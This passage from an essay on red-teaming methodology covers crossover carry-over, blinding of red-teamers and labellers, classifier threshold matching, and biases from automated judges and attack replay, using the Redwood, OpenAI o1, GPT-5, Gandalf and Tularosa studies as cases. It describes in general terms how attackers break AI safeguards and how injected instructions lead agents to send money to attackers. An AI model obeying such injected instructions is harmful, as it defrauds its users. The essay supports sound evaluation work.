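In medicine, the standard remedy for carry-over is a washout period, a gap between treatments that lets the first one wear off. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) notes that crossovers are most common for treatments whose effects disappear when they stop. In *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018), computer science students took a 30-minute break between working in noise and in normal conditions. The researchers still tested for carry-over because it is hard to know how long a break needs to be. Rest may relieve tiredness or irritation,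 but Vegas and colleagues argue that a washout can't work for techniques because people can't unlearn them.

Using longer spells and discarding the early hours has the same problem. Dropping the first two hours of each day would remove the time red-teamers waste on habits from the previous defence, but a trick that works on both defences would still help them in the afternoon. It would also discard the data on how long people took to find a new weakness, which is often what a developer most wants to know.

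The problem remains even when the order is balanced, as it was in the worked case. With three or more defences, a balanced set of orders lets the researcher estimate how attacking one defence affects results on the next. But a trick learned on Monday may still be useful on Thursday, and a model that includes only effects from the previous day won't account for this.

A better option is to have some people attack the same defence twice. Vegas and colleagues describe an experiment by Dias-Neto and Travassos that used the orders AB, BA, AA and essentially BB. In red-teaming, the researcher could compare how much people improve when they stay on A with how their times change when they move from A to B. Doing the same for people who start with B gives the average gap between the defences for attackers with one spell of experience, without assuming that carry-over is equal. However, the estimate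 would be less precise. In the earlier example of 12 red-teamers, the standard error would roughly double, from 2.4 to 4.9 minutes.

For many years, the standard advice was to test for carry-over first and use only the first period if the test found any. Such a test compares the two groups' total times over both spells. With $n$ people, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\left(4\sigma_b^2 + 2\sigma_w^2\right)}$$

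which is 12.5 minutes for those 12 red-teamers. The test would therefore detect a 4-minute difference in carry-over only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm. Detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 900 people. Vegas and colleagues cite a review of 324 two-period crossover trials that tested for carry-over at the 10% level. About 32 should have tested positive by chance alone, and 37 did on one outcome and 34 on the other.

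The researcher could instead decide in advance to use only the first spell, or assign each person to one defence for both spells. Both designs avoid carry-over between the tested defences but lose the comparison within each person. The table shows the typical error of each option, combining the standard error with the 2-minute bias from the worked case. The calculation assumes that transferable tricks last all day and that a second day on the same defence helps equally for both defences.

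| Design | Bias | Typical error, 12 people | Typical error, 120 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover, all data | 2 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Crossover, first two hours of each day discarded | 2 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| First spell only | None | 6.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Parallel groups, two spells each | None | 6.3 minutes | 2.0 minutes |

With 12 people, the biased crossover is about twice as accurate as the designs without carry-over. It would remain more accurate than using the first spell alone unless the difference in carry-over exceeded about 12 minutes. With 120 people the advantage is gone, and parallel groups would be clearly better in a still larger test. Vegas and colleagues similarly recommend keeping all the data from a small experiment even when carry-over appears significant. But the crossover's confidence interval won't account for the bias,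 so the researcher should also report each defence's results separately for people who attacked it first and people who attacked it later.

Redwood could have learned very little from first-day data alone. If three to six contractors took part, only one or two people would have attacked each classifier that day, and some classifiers might have had nobody.

In a long experiment, learning curves are more informative than a single average per defence. The researcher plots time per break against the hours a person has already spent on that defence, and includes hours spent on the other defences as a separate factor. This would show whether a defence is strong only until somebody finds its weakness, and whether time spent on one defence makes people faster on another. Redwood's time records would have suited this analysis, but *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports that the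 system clocked contractors out after five minutes without activity, so it may have missed some of their thinking time.

This approach needs many breaks and an assumption about the shape of the curve. Redwood's roughly 1,330 breaks come to about 95 per classifier for each successive day that contractors spent on it. Even if the breaks were independent, each daily figure would have a margin of error of about 20%. That would be precise enough to detect the time per break halving between a contractor's first and third day on a classifier, but probably not falling by a tenth. A curve also can't fully separate the effect of hours spent on one classifier from the effect of hours spent on the others, because both increase together when the schedule rotates daily.

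## Blinding red-teamers, labellers and researchers

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which defence they are attacking or judging. Red-teamers who work on several defences form opinions about them, and these can affect how they attack. Someone who believes that today's classifier is the improved one may attack it differently from someone who believes it is the old one, even if the two classifiers are identical. Labellers and researchers need blinding too, since they also make decisions that can favour one defence.

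### What each role could change

Knowing which classifier they are attacking can change how long red-teamers persist and which tactics they choose. If they hear that it is the hardened version, some will give up early and others will try harder. They may also skip simple attacks, assuming that the developer has already blocked them. These reactions affect the results in different directions, so a researcher can't easily correct for them afterwards. Redwood hid which of its four classifiers a contractor was attacking, whereas Gandalf's players knew that each success took them to a harder level.

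The researcher can hide a defence's identity by giving it a meaningless code and running every defence through the same web page. The codes should differ from person to person. Otherwise, one red-teamer's remark that "defence K is hopeless" could discourage the others from trying hard against it.

Labellers have the most influence over borderline cases. Suppose red-teamers submit 100 attacks on each of two equally strong defences. In each set, 60 are clear breaks, 20 are clearly not, and 20 are borderline. A labeller who expects the older defence to be weak might count 15 of its borderline attacks as breaks but only 5 of the newer one's. The older defence would then have 75 breaks and the newer one 65. The researcher can prevent this with little effort by mixing all the submissions into one random queue and removing anything that could identify the defence. This includes the date, since a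 labeller who knows the schedule could use it to infer which defence was attacked.

Researchers decide which sessions to discard and which extreme results to exclude. SPIRIT's *Blinding (masking)*, guidance for people planning clinical trials, describes a trial in which an employee outside the research team enters the data so that the researchers can analyse it without knowing who received which treatment. The trial could not hide the treatment from patients or staff, but the person who assessed the patients' recovery did not know which treatment they had received. In a red-teaming study, somebody outside the analysis can replace the defences' names with X and Y. If X is obviously harder to break, the researchers will guess which defence it is, so they should also decide what to exclude before they see any results.

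### OpenAI's study of reasoning compute

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether OpenAI's o1 models resist attacks better when they reason more before answering. Most attacks were automated, but 40 red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They tried to make it violate OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm.

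The researchers concealed the level from red-teamers and randomised the order of the levels, partly to keep effort consistent. They also rotated red-teamers between batches to vary the tactics. In the first phase, red-teamers kept attacking until they had 20 successful prompts at each level, 100 in all, and the researchers reviewed these for diversity and severity. In the second phase, they replayed each prompt on the other four levels, so each level received 80 prompts that had worked on another level.

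| Reasoning level | Mean attempts per success | Rough 95% interval | Replayed prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 8 to 18 | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 11 to 27 | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 11 to 25 | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 11 to 26 | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 15 to 37 | 19% |

The paper gives no intervals. Those in the table assume that every attempt at a given level has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. The average number of attempts per success is then $1/p$, and the standard error of an average over 20 successes is

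$$\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{p\sqrt{20}}$$

or about 22% of the average itself. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because a few skilled people may have supplied many of the 20 prompts.

The data can support a difference between the highest and lowest levels. The highest took 2.1 times as many attempts to break, with an interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.7. The attempts alone don't quite support Zaremba and colleagues' claim that the lowest level is clearly the weakest. If it were as strong as the middle three, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still occur about one time in eight. The gap between levels 4 and 5 would occur by chance about one time in four, and the data show no clear difference among levels 2, 3 and 4.

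Replay also distinguishes the lowest level from the highest. About 29 of the 80 prompts worked on the lowest level and 15 on the highest, a difference of 17.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 14. The top three levels differ by only a prompt or two, and the paper treats them as similar.

However, the levels were tested on different sets of 80 prompts. The lowest level's set included 20 that had beaten the highest level, and the highest level's set included 20 that had beaten the lowest. If prompts that beat a stronger level also transfer better, this difference would exaggerate the gap. Comparing the two levels on the 60 prompts they shared would be fairer, but the paper does not report that comparison.

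### How a defence gives itself away

Red-teamers may have worked out the concealed reasoning level from the wait, since more reasoning generally takes longer. The paper's account of the campaign does not mention disguising the delay or asking red-teamers which level they thought they were attacking. If they tried less hard against what seemed to be a stronger model, the highest level would have looked more robust than it was.

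A researcher can hide differences in reply speed between defences by showing every reply after the same delay. Suppose one defence replies in 5 seconds and another in 40, and the researcher shows all replies after 45. A red-teamer who takes a minute to write each attempt would then make 34 attempts an hour against the faster defence instead of 55, which is a substantial loss of data. If the slower reply is part of what protects the system, the researcher should also subtract the added waiting time when calculating time per break.

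The wording of refusals can also reveal which defence a red-teamer is facing. A separate classifier may show the same fixed message whenever it blocks a request, while a chatbot's own refusals usually vary in wording. If the classifiers all protect the same chatbot, the researcher can use one standard message for all of them. Differences in style between chatbots are much harder to hide, because red-teamers need to see the replies.

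OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a comparison with this problem. Twenty-five people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help planning violent attacks. They saw unlabelled replies from gpt-5-thinking and an older model, o3, and rated which was safer. They preferred gpt-5-thinking 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval of 63.7 to 66.5%.

Because the same person saw both replies at the same point in a conversation, neither model could benefit from having less skilled or more tired red-teamers. But removing the names may not have hidden which model was which. OpenAI attributes the result to the amount of detail in the replies and to GPT-5's training in "safe completions", which teaches it to answer as helpfully as safety allows instead of refusing, whereas the card describes o3 as trained to refuse. Anyone familiar with o3 might have recognised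 it, and might have expected the newer model to be safer. There is no evidence that this affected the ratings, and differences in detail are a legitimate reason to prefer one reply.

The interval is also too narrow to account for differences between 25 people. Its width corresponds to about 4,500 independent ratings, or 180 per person. If the red-teamers' preference rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error would be about 4 points rather than 1.4. The preference for gpt-5-thinking would still be far from chance.

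The effect is less impressive than the card suggests. OpenAI calls it large and reports a Cohen's h (a standard measure of the gap between two percentages) of 0.61, but this compares 65.1% with 34.9%, which must add up to 100%. Comparing 65.1% with the 50% expected from two equally safe models gives an h of about 0.31. The ratings also record only which model seemed safer, so they don't measure how often either gave dangerous help.

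Displayed scores can also identify a classifier. With a tool like Redwood's, red-teamers see the score change as they edit, and they may notice that one classifier's scores stay near zero while another's are more spread out. The researcher can put all the scores on a common scale, such as the percentage of harmless texts that score lower. If every classifier blocks a quarter of harmless texts, an attack would then need to score below 75 to pass, whichever classifier it is tested on.

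None of these measures hides how hard a classifier is to break. A red-teamer who succeeds every ten minutes on Monday and fails all day on Tuesday will start to guess which classifier they are attacking, particularly in a crossover design.

### Asking participants to guess

The simplest test of blinding is to ask people which defence they think they faced. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index for summarising the answers. In its simplest form, the researcher calculates it separately for each group:

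$$\text{blinding index} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{incorrect guesses}}{\text{all people asked}}$$

People who say they don't know count only in the denominator. An index of 1 means everybody guessed correctly, and −1 means everybody guessed wrongly. With two possible answers, random guessing gives an average index of 0.

Suppose 20 red-teamers attack a baseline classifier and 20 others attack a hardened one. Afterwards, the researcher explains that there were two versions and asks each person which one they attacked.

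| Classifier attacked | Guessed baseline | Guessed hardened | Didn't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Hardened | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0.30 |

Both groups guessed better than chance, but each index has a margin of error of roughly 0.35, so the second group's result could be luck. A study with six people per classifier would detect only very obvious failures of blinding.

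The researcher should report both groups because a single index can mislead. If 12 people in each group had guessed "hardened" and four had guessed "baseline", the index would be 0.40 for the hardened classifier and −0.40 for the baseline. Red-teamers in both groups would have tended to suspect they were facing the hardened version, regardless of which version they actually faced.

A high index also doesn't prove that anything leaked. Suppose the two classifiers look identical, and 15 of the 20 people attacking the baseline break it, while 5 of the 20 attacking the hardened version do. If everyone who succeeds guesses "baseline" and everyone who fails guesses "hardened", the index is 0.50 in both groups. People based their guesses on their results, so the guesses didn't affect those results. Clinical trials have the same problem because patients who recover tend to guess that they received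 the real drug. CONSORT, a reporting standard for those trials, dropped its recommendation to test blinding because participants' answers can be misleading about why blinding failed.

It helps to ask red-teamers early which classifier they think they have, ideally before anyone has broken one, and to ask for their reasons. A reason like "it replied slowly" points to a leak that the researcher can fix, unlike "I couldn't break it". At the end, the researcher can compare guesses among people with the same result. In the example, all 20 people who succeeded guessed "baseline" whichever classifier they had faced, so there is no sign of a leak.

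The index also needs adjusting when there are more than two defences. A random guess among Redwood's four classifiers would be right a quarter of the time, giving an average index of −0.50 rather than 0. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) argue that both this index and the older James index have considerable weaknesses even in ordinary trials, and they propose another method. For a small red-teaming study, the full table of guesses is probably more useful than any index.

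### The framing of instructions

Instructions give red-teamers expectations even when they don't know which defence they face. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 manual and 190 automated red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that the instructions varied greatly. They also used simulations with an AI attacker to measure how much such differences matter.

The original instructions came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI. An AI model rewrote each of the five sets for three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model then produced 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five models, which could include itself. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results, which a different AI model judged.

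| Feature of the instructions | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some of these differences are as large as the differences researchers might hope to find between two defences. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the target model.

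The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm and the level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied, than for examples and definitions. Whether the instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so something else about those originals could explain the differences, as the researchers acknowledge. The main patterns held when they repeated the simulations with a stronger AI model as the attacker and again with one as the target.

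Giving everyone the same instructions may not make a comparison neutral. Against one heavily guarded model, GLM-5.2, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions described the harm broadly and 5.3% when they were very specific. Across all five models, the success rate fell only from 14.6% to 12.5%, so specific instructions would make GLM-5.2 look better relative to the others. A researcher worried about this can write two versions of the instructions and randomly assign both within each defence.

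People might ignore a definition that changes an AI attacker's behaviour, or be discouraged by a warning that a model would process as text. Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for those studies.

### The Tularosa study

A large experiment in network security gives more direct evidence of how information affects human attackers. In *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), more than 130 professional red-teamers tried to penetrate a simulated company network of 50 real machines. For some participants, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

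Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the first day's results for 123 of the participants. Their measures included the average number of security alerts from attempts to use a well-known exploit on real machines, and the number of successful exploits that participants reported.

| Group | People | Alerts per person | Successes reported |
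|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys reduced both alerts and reported successes, whether or not participants had been told about the possible deception. Telling them increased the reduction in alerts from about 1 to 3, but shrank the reduction in reported successes from 6.1 to 2.9. A study with only one of these groups could have given a very different impression of how much decoys help.

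Telling participants about the deception also changed their tactics. Among those facing decoys, informed participants took 12 minutes on average to first interact with one, compared with 21 minutes for uninformed participants. They also aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think they were hunting for the deception. But only 11 informed participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 uninformed participants.

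The wording of the warning may matter too. In an earlier pilot, learning specifically that there were decoys slowed participants' first actions. An account from the computing association USENIX describes a similar experiment in which informed red-teamers became more cautious and avoided machines running Windows XP, although the decoys included both Windows XP and Windows 7 machines. Knowing about the decoys did not help them tell real machines from fake ones.

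Some people who received the warning but faced no decoys blamed deception for their failures. One reported that the network was full of deception and that they had spent most of the day on dead ends. However, the warning alone had no statistically significant effect.

The comparison between groups is weaker than it would be if the 123 participants had been assigned individually. Participants attended in sessions of up to ten, and the researchers usually put a whole session in the same group to keep people from influencing one another. After exclusions, 15 sessions remained, so an unusual day or batch of recruits could have affected much of a group. The 2021 paper also leaves out comparisons that were not statistically significant, which makes the overall pattern look more consistent than it may have been.

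The study also illustrates why researchers need blinding. People without decoys typed more, averaging about 10,600 keystrokes against 8,700 for those with decoys (P = 0.047). Before this comparison, experts had removed 16 people with very low counts, which they attributed to recording errors. A low count could also come from someone who stopped making progress because of the decoys. The paper does not report whether the experts knew which group each person was in. With a result this close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, different decisions about a few people could have changed the conclusion.

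At the end of the first day, participants also took something close to a guess test. They described how strongly they believed there was deception on the network, and two raters scored the answers from 1 (definitely none) to 5 (definitely some). The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without. The warning made a smaller difference (3.21 with it and 2.58 without), which could be due to chance (P = 0.125). Participants therefore seem to have detected the decoys to some extent, so those who had not been warned were not necessarily still blind by the evening.

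A later dissertation, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, examined the network traffic from the same study and concluded that decoys are significantly more effective when attackers know about them. This supports the earlier analysis but isn't independent evidence, because the participants were the same.

### Attackers who know their target

The main objection to blinding red-teamers is that real attackers usually know what they are attacking. They can read the developer's documentation and search for published attacks. AISI's experts, for example, broke the earlier of their two systems quickly by using a public vulnerability. Someone who did not know which system they were attacking might not have looked for it. A blinded test can therefore make a defence seem stronger than it will be in use.

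The researcher can answer this by adding an informed group for each defence, as in the Tularosa study. The blinded groups show how the defences compare when attackers have the same information and expectations, and the informed groups show how that changes when attackers can also use what is publicly known. If a defence does well only in the blinded groups, its developer should probably start by defending against the published attacks.

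The drawback is the number of people required. Suppose $n$ red-teamers are split equally between the four groups of a parallel design, and individual results have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average difference between the defences has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while the estimated effect of information on that difference has a standard error of $4\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Estimating that effect as precisely as the average difference would take four times as many people.

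A study with a dozen experts is too small for that. It could instead have everyone work blind at first, then tell a randomly chosen half which defence they are attacking before a final session on it. The other half would stay blind, so the researcher could separate the benefit of the information from that of practice. The blind stage has to come first because people can't forget what they have been told.

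The researcher also has to decide what "informed" means. A product's name, its technical documentation and a folder of published attacks would help red-teamers to very different degrees, so each defence's informed group should get the same kind of information. Blinding hardly reduces realism for two unreleased classifiers from the same developer, because outsiders would have little to look up. For two public chatbots, the informed result better predicts how long each will last in use. Labellers and researchers should stay blind in either case, because what an attacker knows is irrelevant to whether an attack caused a real failure of the defence.

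## Matching the classifiers' settings and judging the attacks

Even with randomly assigned red-teamers, equal hours and blinded labellers, a comparison will favour a classifier that blocks more of everything. To prevent this, the researcher has to set the classifiers' thresholds before the red-teaming starts so that they inconvenience ordinary users about equally. Afterwards, somebody has to decide which submitted attacks exposed real classifier failures, and mistakes in those decisions can also change the result.

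### Matching the thresholds

Suppose a company gives one classifier two names. "Version 1" blocks texts that score above 0.5, and "version 2" blocks texts that score above 0.2. Out of 1,000 harmless texts, version 1 blocks 20 and version 2 blocks 100. Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 get past version 1 and 80 get past version 2. Version 2 looks two and a half times as robust, although the company has changed only the threshold.

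The simplest remedy is to let every classifier block the same share of harmless text, such as 1%. The researcher runs every classifier on the same harmless texts, sets each threshold at the score that only 1% of the texts exceed, and checks the result on a fresh sample. The samples need to be large, because a classifier that blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless texts could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Two classifiers that seem to match could therefore easily differ by a factor of two.

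Redwood matched its four classifiers on the quality of the stories. According to *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, contractors compared pairs of sentences from the unfiltered language model and chose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. The team used these choices to estimate how often people would prefer the filtered system's sentence at each possible threshold. A rate of 50% would mean filtering did not reduce quality. For each classifier, the team took the lowest threshold that kept the lower end of the rate's 95% confidence interval above 48%. If a classifier blocked every available sentence for a prompt, that prompt counted as a loss.

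The team then checked the chosen thresholds on 5,000 new prompts and measured how much harmless text each classifier blocked:

| Classifier | Threshold | Preference for filtered text | Harmless snippets blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 49.3% | 25.5% |
| +manual | 0.208% | 49.6% | 27.0% |
| +paraphrases | 0.174% | 49.2% | 27.8% |
| +tool-assisted | 0.18% | 49.4% | 24.5% |

The differences in the last column are larger than chance would produce, since they are based on nearly 98,000 harmless snippets. But the final classifier blocked the smallest share of harmless text of the four, so strictness can't explain why it took twice as long to break as the baseline. The two middle classifiers blocked slightly more than the baseline, which might account for a small part of their advantage over it. Contractors could not see that the thresholds differed, because the tool rescaled the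 scores so that the target was always 0.05.

Blocking a quarter of harmless text was tolerable only because the system could discard a sentence and write another. But a chatbot can't replace its user's question, and Anthropic's recent classifiers refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Two classifiers might rank differently at 0.1% than at 25%, so the researcher should match them at a rate of blocking harmless text that the developer would accept.

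The match also depends on which harmless texts the researcher uses. Pfister and colleagues tested Gandalf's defences on 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and on 60 legitimate prompts they had written to look suspicious. For most defences, the share of prompts that got through differed greatly between the two sets. Classifiers that match on ordinary conversation may therefore be badly mismatched for a user who works on sensitive subjects, such as a toxicologist.

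Some defences have no threshold to match. Gandalf's longer security instruction made the chatbot's replies to harmless prompts shorter and changed their content, even when it did not cause a refusal. Counting blocked prompts would miss this drawback. Pfister and colleagues say they put more work into tuning the long instruction than into tuning the second call to the model, which checks for leaks, so they advise against using their results to rank the types of defence.

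A carelessly built defence can block the same share of harmless text as a careful one while stopping fewer attacks, so matching false-positive rates would not have made the comparison fair. Redwood handled this well by training 25 versions of each classifier, with the same range of settings, and picking the best version of each by the same rule.

### Deciding what counts as a break

In Gandalf, a player either has found the password or hasn't, but most harms need a written definition. In its definition, Redwood told labellers to go by "the most natural interpretation of the text", and an accompanying document covered difficult cases. Labellers first had to match the team's answers on ten snippets, and Redwood did not tell them where each snippet came from.

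The person who wrote an attack is a poor judge of it because they have just spent half an hour trying to make it work. In Redwood's final test, labellers judged 16% of the rewrites harmless.

Attacks are also much harder to judge than ordinary text. Redwood's pairs of labellers disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial snippets, compared with 0.39% of ordinary ones. This is unsurprising, since a sentence that a contractor has edited until the classifier no longer detects an injury will often leave people unsure whether it describes one.

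If labellers make mistakes independently, disagreement on 10.2% of attacks means each labeller is wrong about 5% of the time. Adding a third, equally accurate labeller to settle disagreements would reduce the error rate to just under 1%. Redwood had a more trusted auditor settle them, which should have reduced errors further. But people tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous sentences, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

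A mistake in Redwood's labelling shows how borderline cases can affect a comparison. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, labellers of the final test had to answer "yes" or "no", without the "unsure" option they had used before, so they marked many borderline rewrites as injuries. If attacks on the stronger classifiers were more often borderline, as the team believed, those classifiers would have looked weaker than they were. For example, if 10% of the baseline's breaks and 25% of the final classifier's were too vague to count, excluding them would raise the time per break from 13 to about 14 minutes for the baseline and from 26 to about 35 minutes for the final classifier, increasing the ratio from 2.0 to 2.4.

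A precise definition can also favour one defence. *Render Before Reading*, the study of turning text into images, used two definitions of a successful attack. The strict one counted an attack only if the AI agent did exactly what the attacker wanted, such as sending money to the right account. The relaxed one also counted attempts with the wrong details.

| GPT-5.4 mini | Tasks broken, text | Tasks broken, image | Ratio |
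|---|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | 29.2% | 7.7% | 3.8 |
| Relaxed definition | 32.3% | 12.3% | 2.6 |

Models sometimes miscopy long account numbers from images, which may explain part of the difference. An agent that obeys the attacker but gets a digit wrong has still been fooled, even though the attacker receives nothing. The strict definition is better for estimating losses, and the relaxed one is better for testing whether the agent resists the attacker's instructions. A researcher should choose the main definition before seeing any results, and reporting both takes little extra work.

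### Rating severity

Time per break does not measure how bad each failure was. To compare the classifiers on this, one Redwood researcher rated ten rewrites against each classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity), without knowing which classifier each rewrite had targeted. Rewrites against the classifiers with more adversarial training tended to score lower, and *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes them as "somewhat less egregious".

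This suggests that the final classifier was better in a way that the doubled time per break does not reflect. However, the evidence is weak. If ratings for one classifier typically varied by about two points, a comparison based on ten rewrites per classifier would have a margin of error of almost two points. Fifty rewrites per classifier would reduce the margin to 0.8. A second rater would also show how much the scores depend on one person's taste.

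The score also combined how bad an injury was with how likely it was that one had occurred. The highest-rated example against the baseline revealed that a character had only one hand left, while the highest-rated one against the final classifier only implied that somebody's father had died. Death is worse than losing a hand, so the lower ratings may mainly reflect vaguer writing. Separate scores for severity and likelihood would have shown whether they do.

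With enough ratings, the researcher could calculate the time per severe break. Suppose 30% of the baseline's breaks and 10% of the final classifier's were severe. At 13 and 26 minutes per break, a severe break would take about 43 minutes against the baseline and 260 against the final classifier, a sixfold difference. A developer mostly worried about the worst failures would care more about this difference than about the doubling in time per break overall.

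### How a judge's mistakes shrink the gap

In large studies, an AI model often judges the attacks instead of a person. Both make two kinds of mistake, missing real breaks and accepting attacks that failed. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these affect the attack success rate. If a share $\alpha$ of attempts really succeeds, and the judge recognises a share $t$ of the successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the failures, the expected measured rate is

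$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts on each of two defences, and the same judge assesses every attempt. The judge recognises 90% of successful attempts and wrongly counts 5% of failed attempts as successful.

| | Weak defence | Strong defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breaks | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Real breaks that the judge accepts | 180 | 18 | 10 |
| Failed attempts that the judge accepts | 40 | 49 | |
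| Total that the judge accepts | 220 | 67 | 3.3 |

The strong defence is ten times as good but looks only about three times as good, because most of its apparent breaks are mistakes by the judge. Even a perfect defence would appear to fail 50 times, so further improvement could not raise the measured ratio above 4.4.

The researcher can try to subtract the errors, but the result is very sensitive to the judge's error rate, $f$. The 67 accepted attempts imply a true success rate of 2% if the researcher uses the correct $f$ of 5%, but only 0.8% if the researcher uses 6%.

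It is usually better to have careful people recheck every attempt the judge accepted. In the example, they would read 287 attempts instead of 2,000. If they remove all the mistakes, 180 breaks remain against the weak defence and 18 against the strong one, which gives the true ratio of ten. The judge still missed a tenth of the real breaks, but this doesn't change the ratio because it missed the same share for both defences.

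A judge with the same error rates for both defences will rank them correctly on average, as long as it accepts successful attacks more often than failed ones. A judge whose error rates differ between the defences is a more serious problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates could still be 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge recognised 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly counted 16% of its safe replies as failures, but recognised 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly counted 30% of its safe replies as failures. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a judge is fair.

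In a 2024 study, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used two automated judges on the same type of attack. The success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT, which reversed the ranking.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison valid. Conceptual coherence means that the two quantities the researcher wants to estimate are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that the measured rates estimate those quantities accurately. To define a quantity, the researcher must specify what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, and what resources and information the attackers have.

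The comparison between one attempt and 392 lacks conceptual coherence, and no amount of careful judging could fix it.

An attack success rate can be an invalid measure if the test requests aren't clearly harmful, because a model that answers them scores high without doing anything dangerous. The 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent to Llama 2 included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, the researchers considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two clearly acceptable.

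Most of the paper's examples involve automated attacks, but the same conditions apply to human red-teamers. If they choose their own goals, those facing the stronger defence may turn to milder requests that get past it more easily. The researcher should therefore assign the same goals in the same proportions for every defence. If a red-teamer gives up on a goal and takes another, the first should still count as a failure.

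Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system. Even 100 rechecked attempts per system may be too few to estimate these rates well. If experts recheck 100 failed attempts against a defence and find that the judge wrongly counted five as successful, the judge's true error rate on failed attempts could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. That range is too wide to correct the result for a defence that really fails 2% of the time. Human studies have an advantage because they usually produce few enough apparent breaks for several people to read every one.

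Researchers can still learn from tests that don't meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a lot of red-teaming aims to find out whether a failure is possible, and a single confirmed break is enough to show that it is.

### The logic of replay

Replaying attacks that red-teamers kept because they worked on one defence makes every other defence look better by comparison. This bias remains even though giving every defence identical attacks seems to avoid differences in effort.

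Suppose that, of all the attacks red-teamers might try on two defences, A and B, 10 break both, 10 break only A and 10 break only B. A researcher who collects the 20 attacks that break A and replays them on B will see only 10 succeed. B will look stronger than A, although 20 attacks break each defence. For the same reason, a developer who replays attacks that broke last year's classifier on this year's will usually see an improvement, even if there has been none.

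A full matrix like Redwood's reveals the problem:

| | Attacks that break A | Attacks that break B | Found on A, work on B | Found on B, work on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| A weaker, with all of B's weaknesses and 20 more | 30 | 10 | 33% | 100% |

If $n_A$ attacks break A, $n_B$ break B and $m$ break both, the two replay rates are $m/n_A$ and $m/n_B$. Dividing one by the other gives

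$$\frac{m/n_A}{m/n_B} = \frac{n_B}{n_A}$$

so the two rates together show how many weaknesses B has compared with A, and neither can show this alone. In the second row, 33% divided by 100% correctly gives B a third as many weaknesses as A. The calculation assumes that the red-teamers drew evenly from the same pool of possible attacks. In practice they adapt to whatever they are attacking, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

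The diagonal of the matrix shows how each defence does when it is tested on the attacks found against it. For Redwood's classifiers, these entries were 100% by construction. A chatbot with some randomness in its replies might block the same attack the next time, so it is worth rerunning the attacks on the original chatbot to see how many of the successes were partly luck. If only 60% work again on the original and 45% work on another chatbot, the second chatbot is not much stronger.

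Researchers have met the same problem when building difficult tests of language understanding. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 different models to filter easy examples out of test sets. The stronger the filtering model, the harder the test became for other models. In smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to fool a particular model, all models scored lower, but the targeted model's scores fell disproportionately. A safety test made from attacks on one classifier has the same bias.

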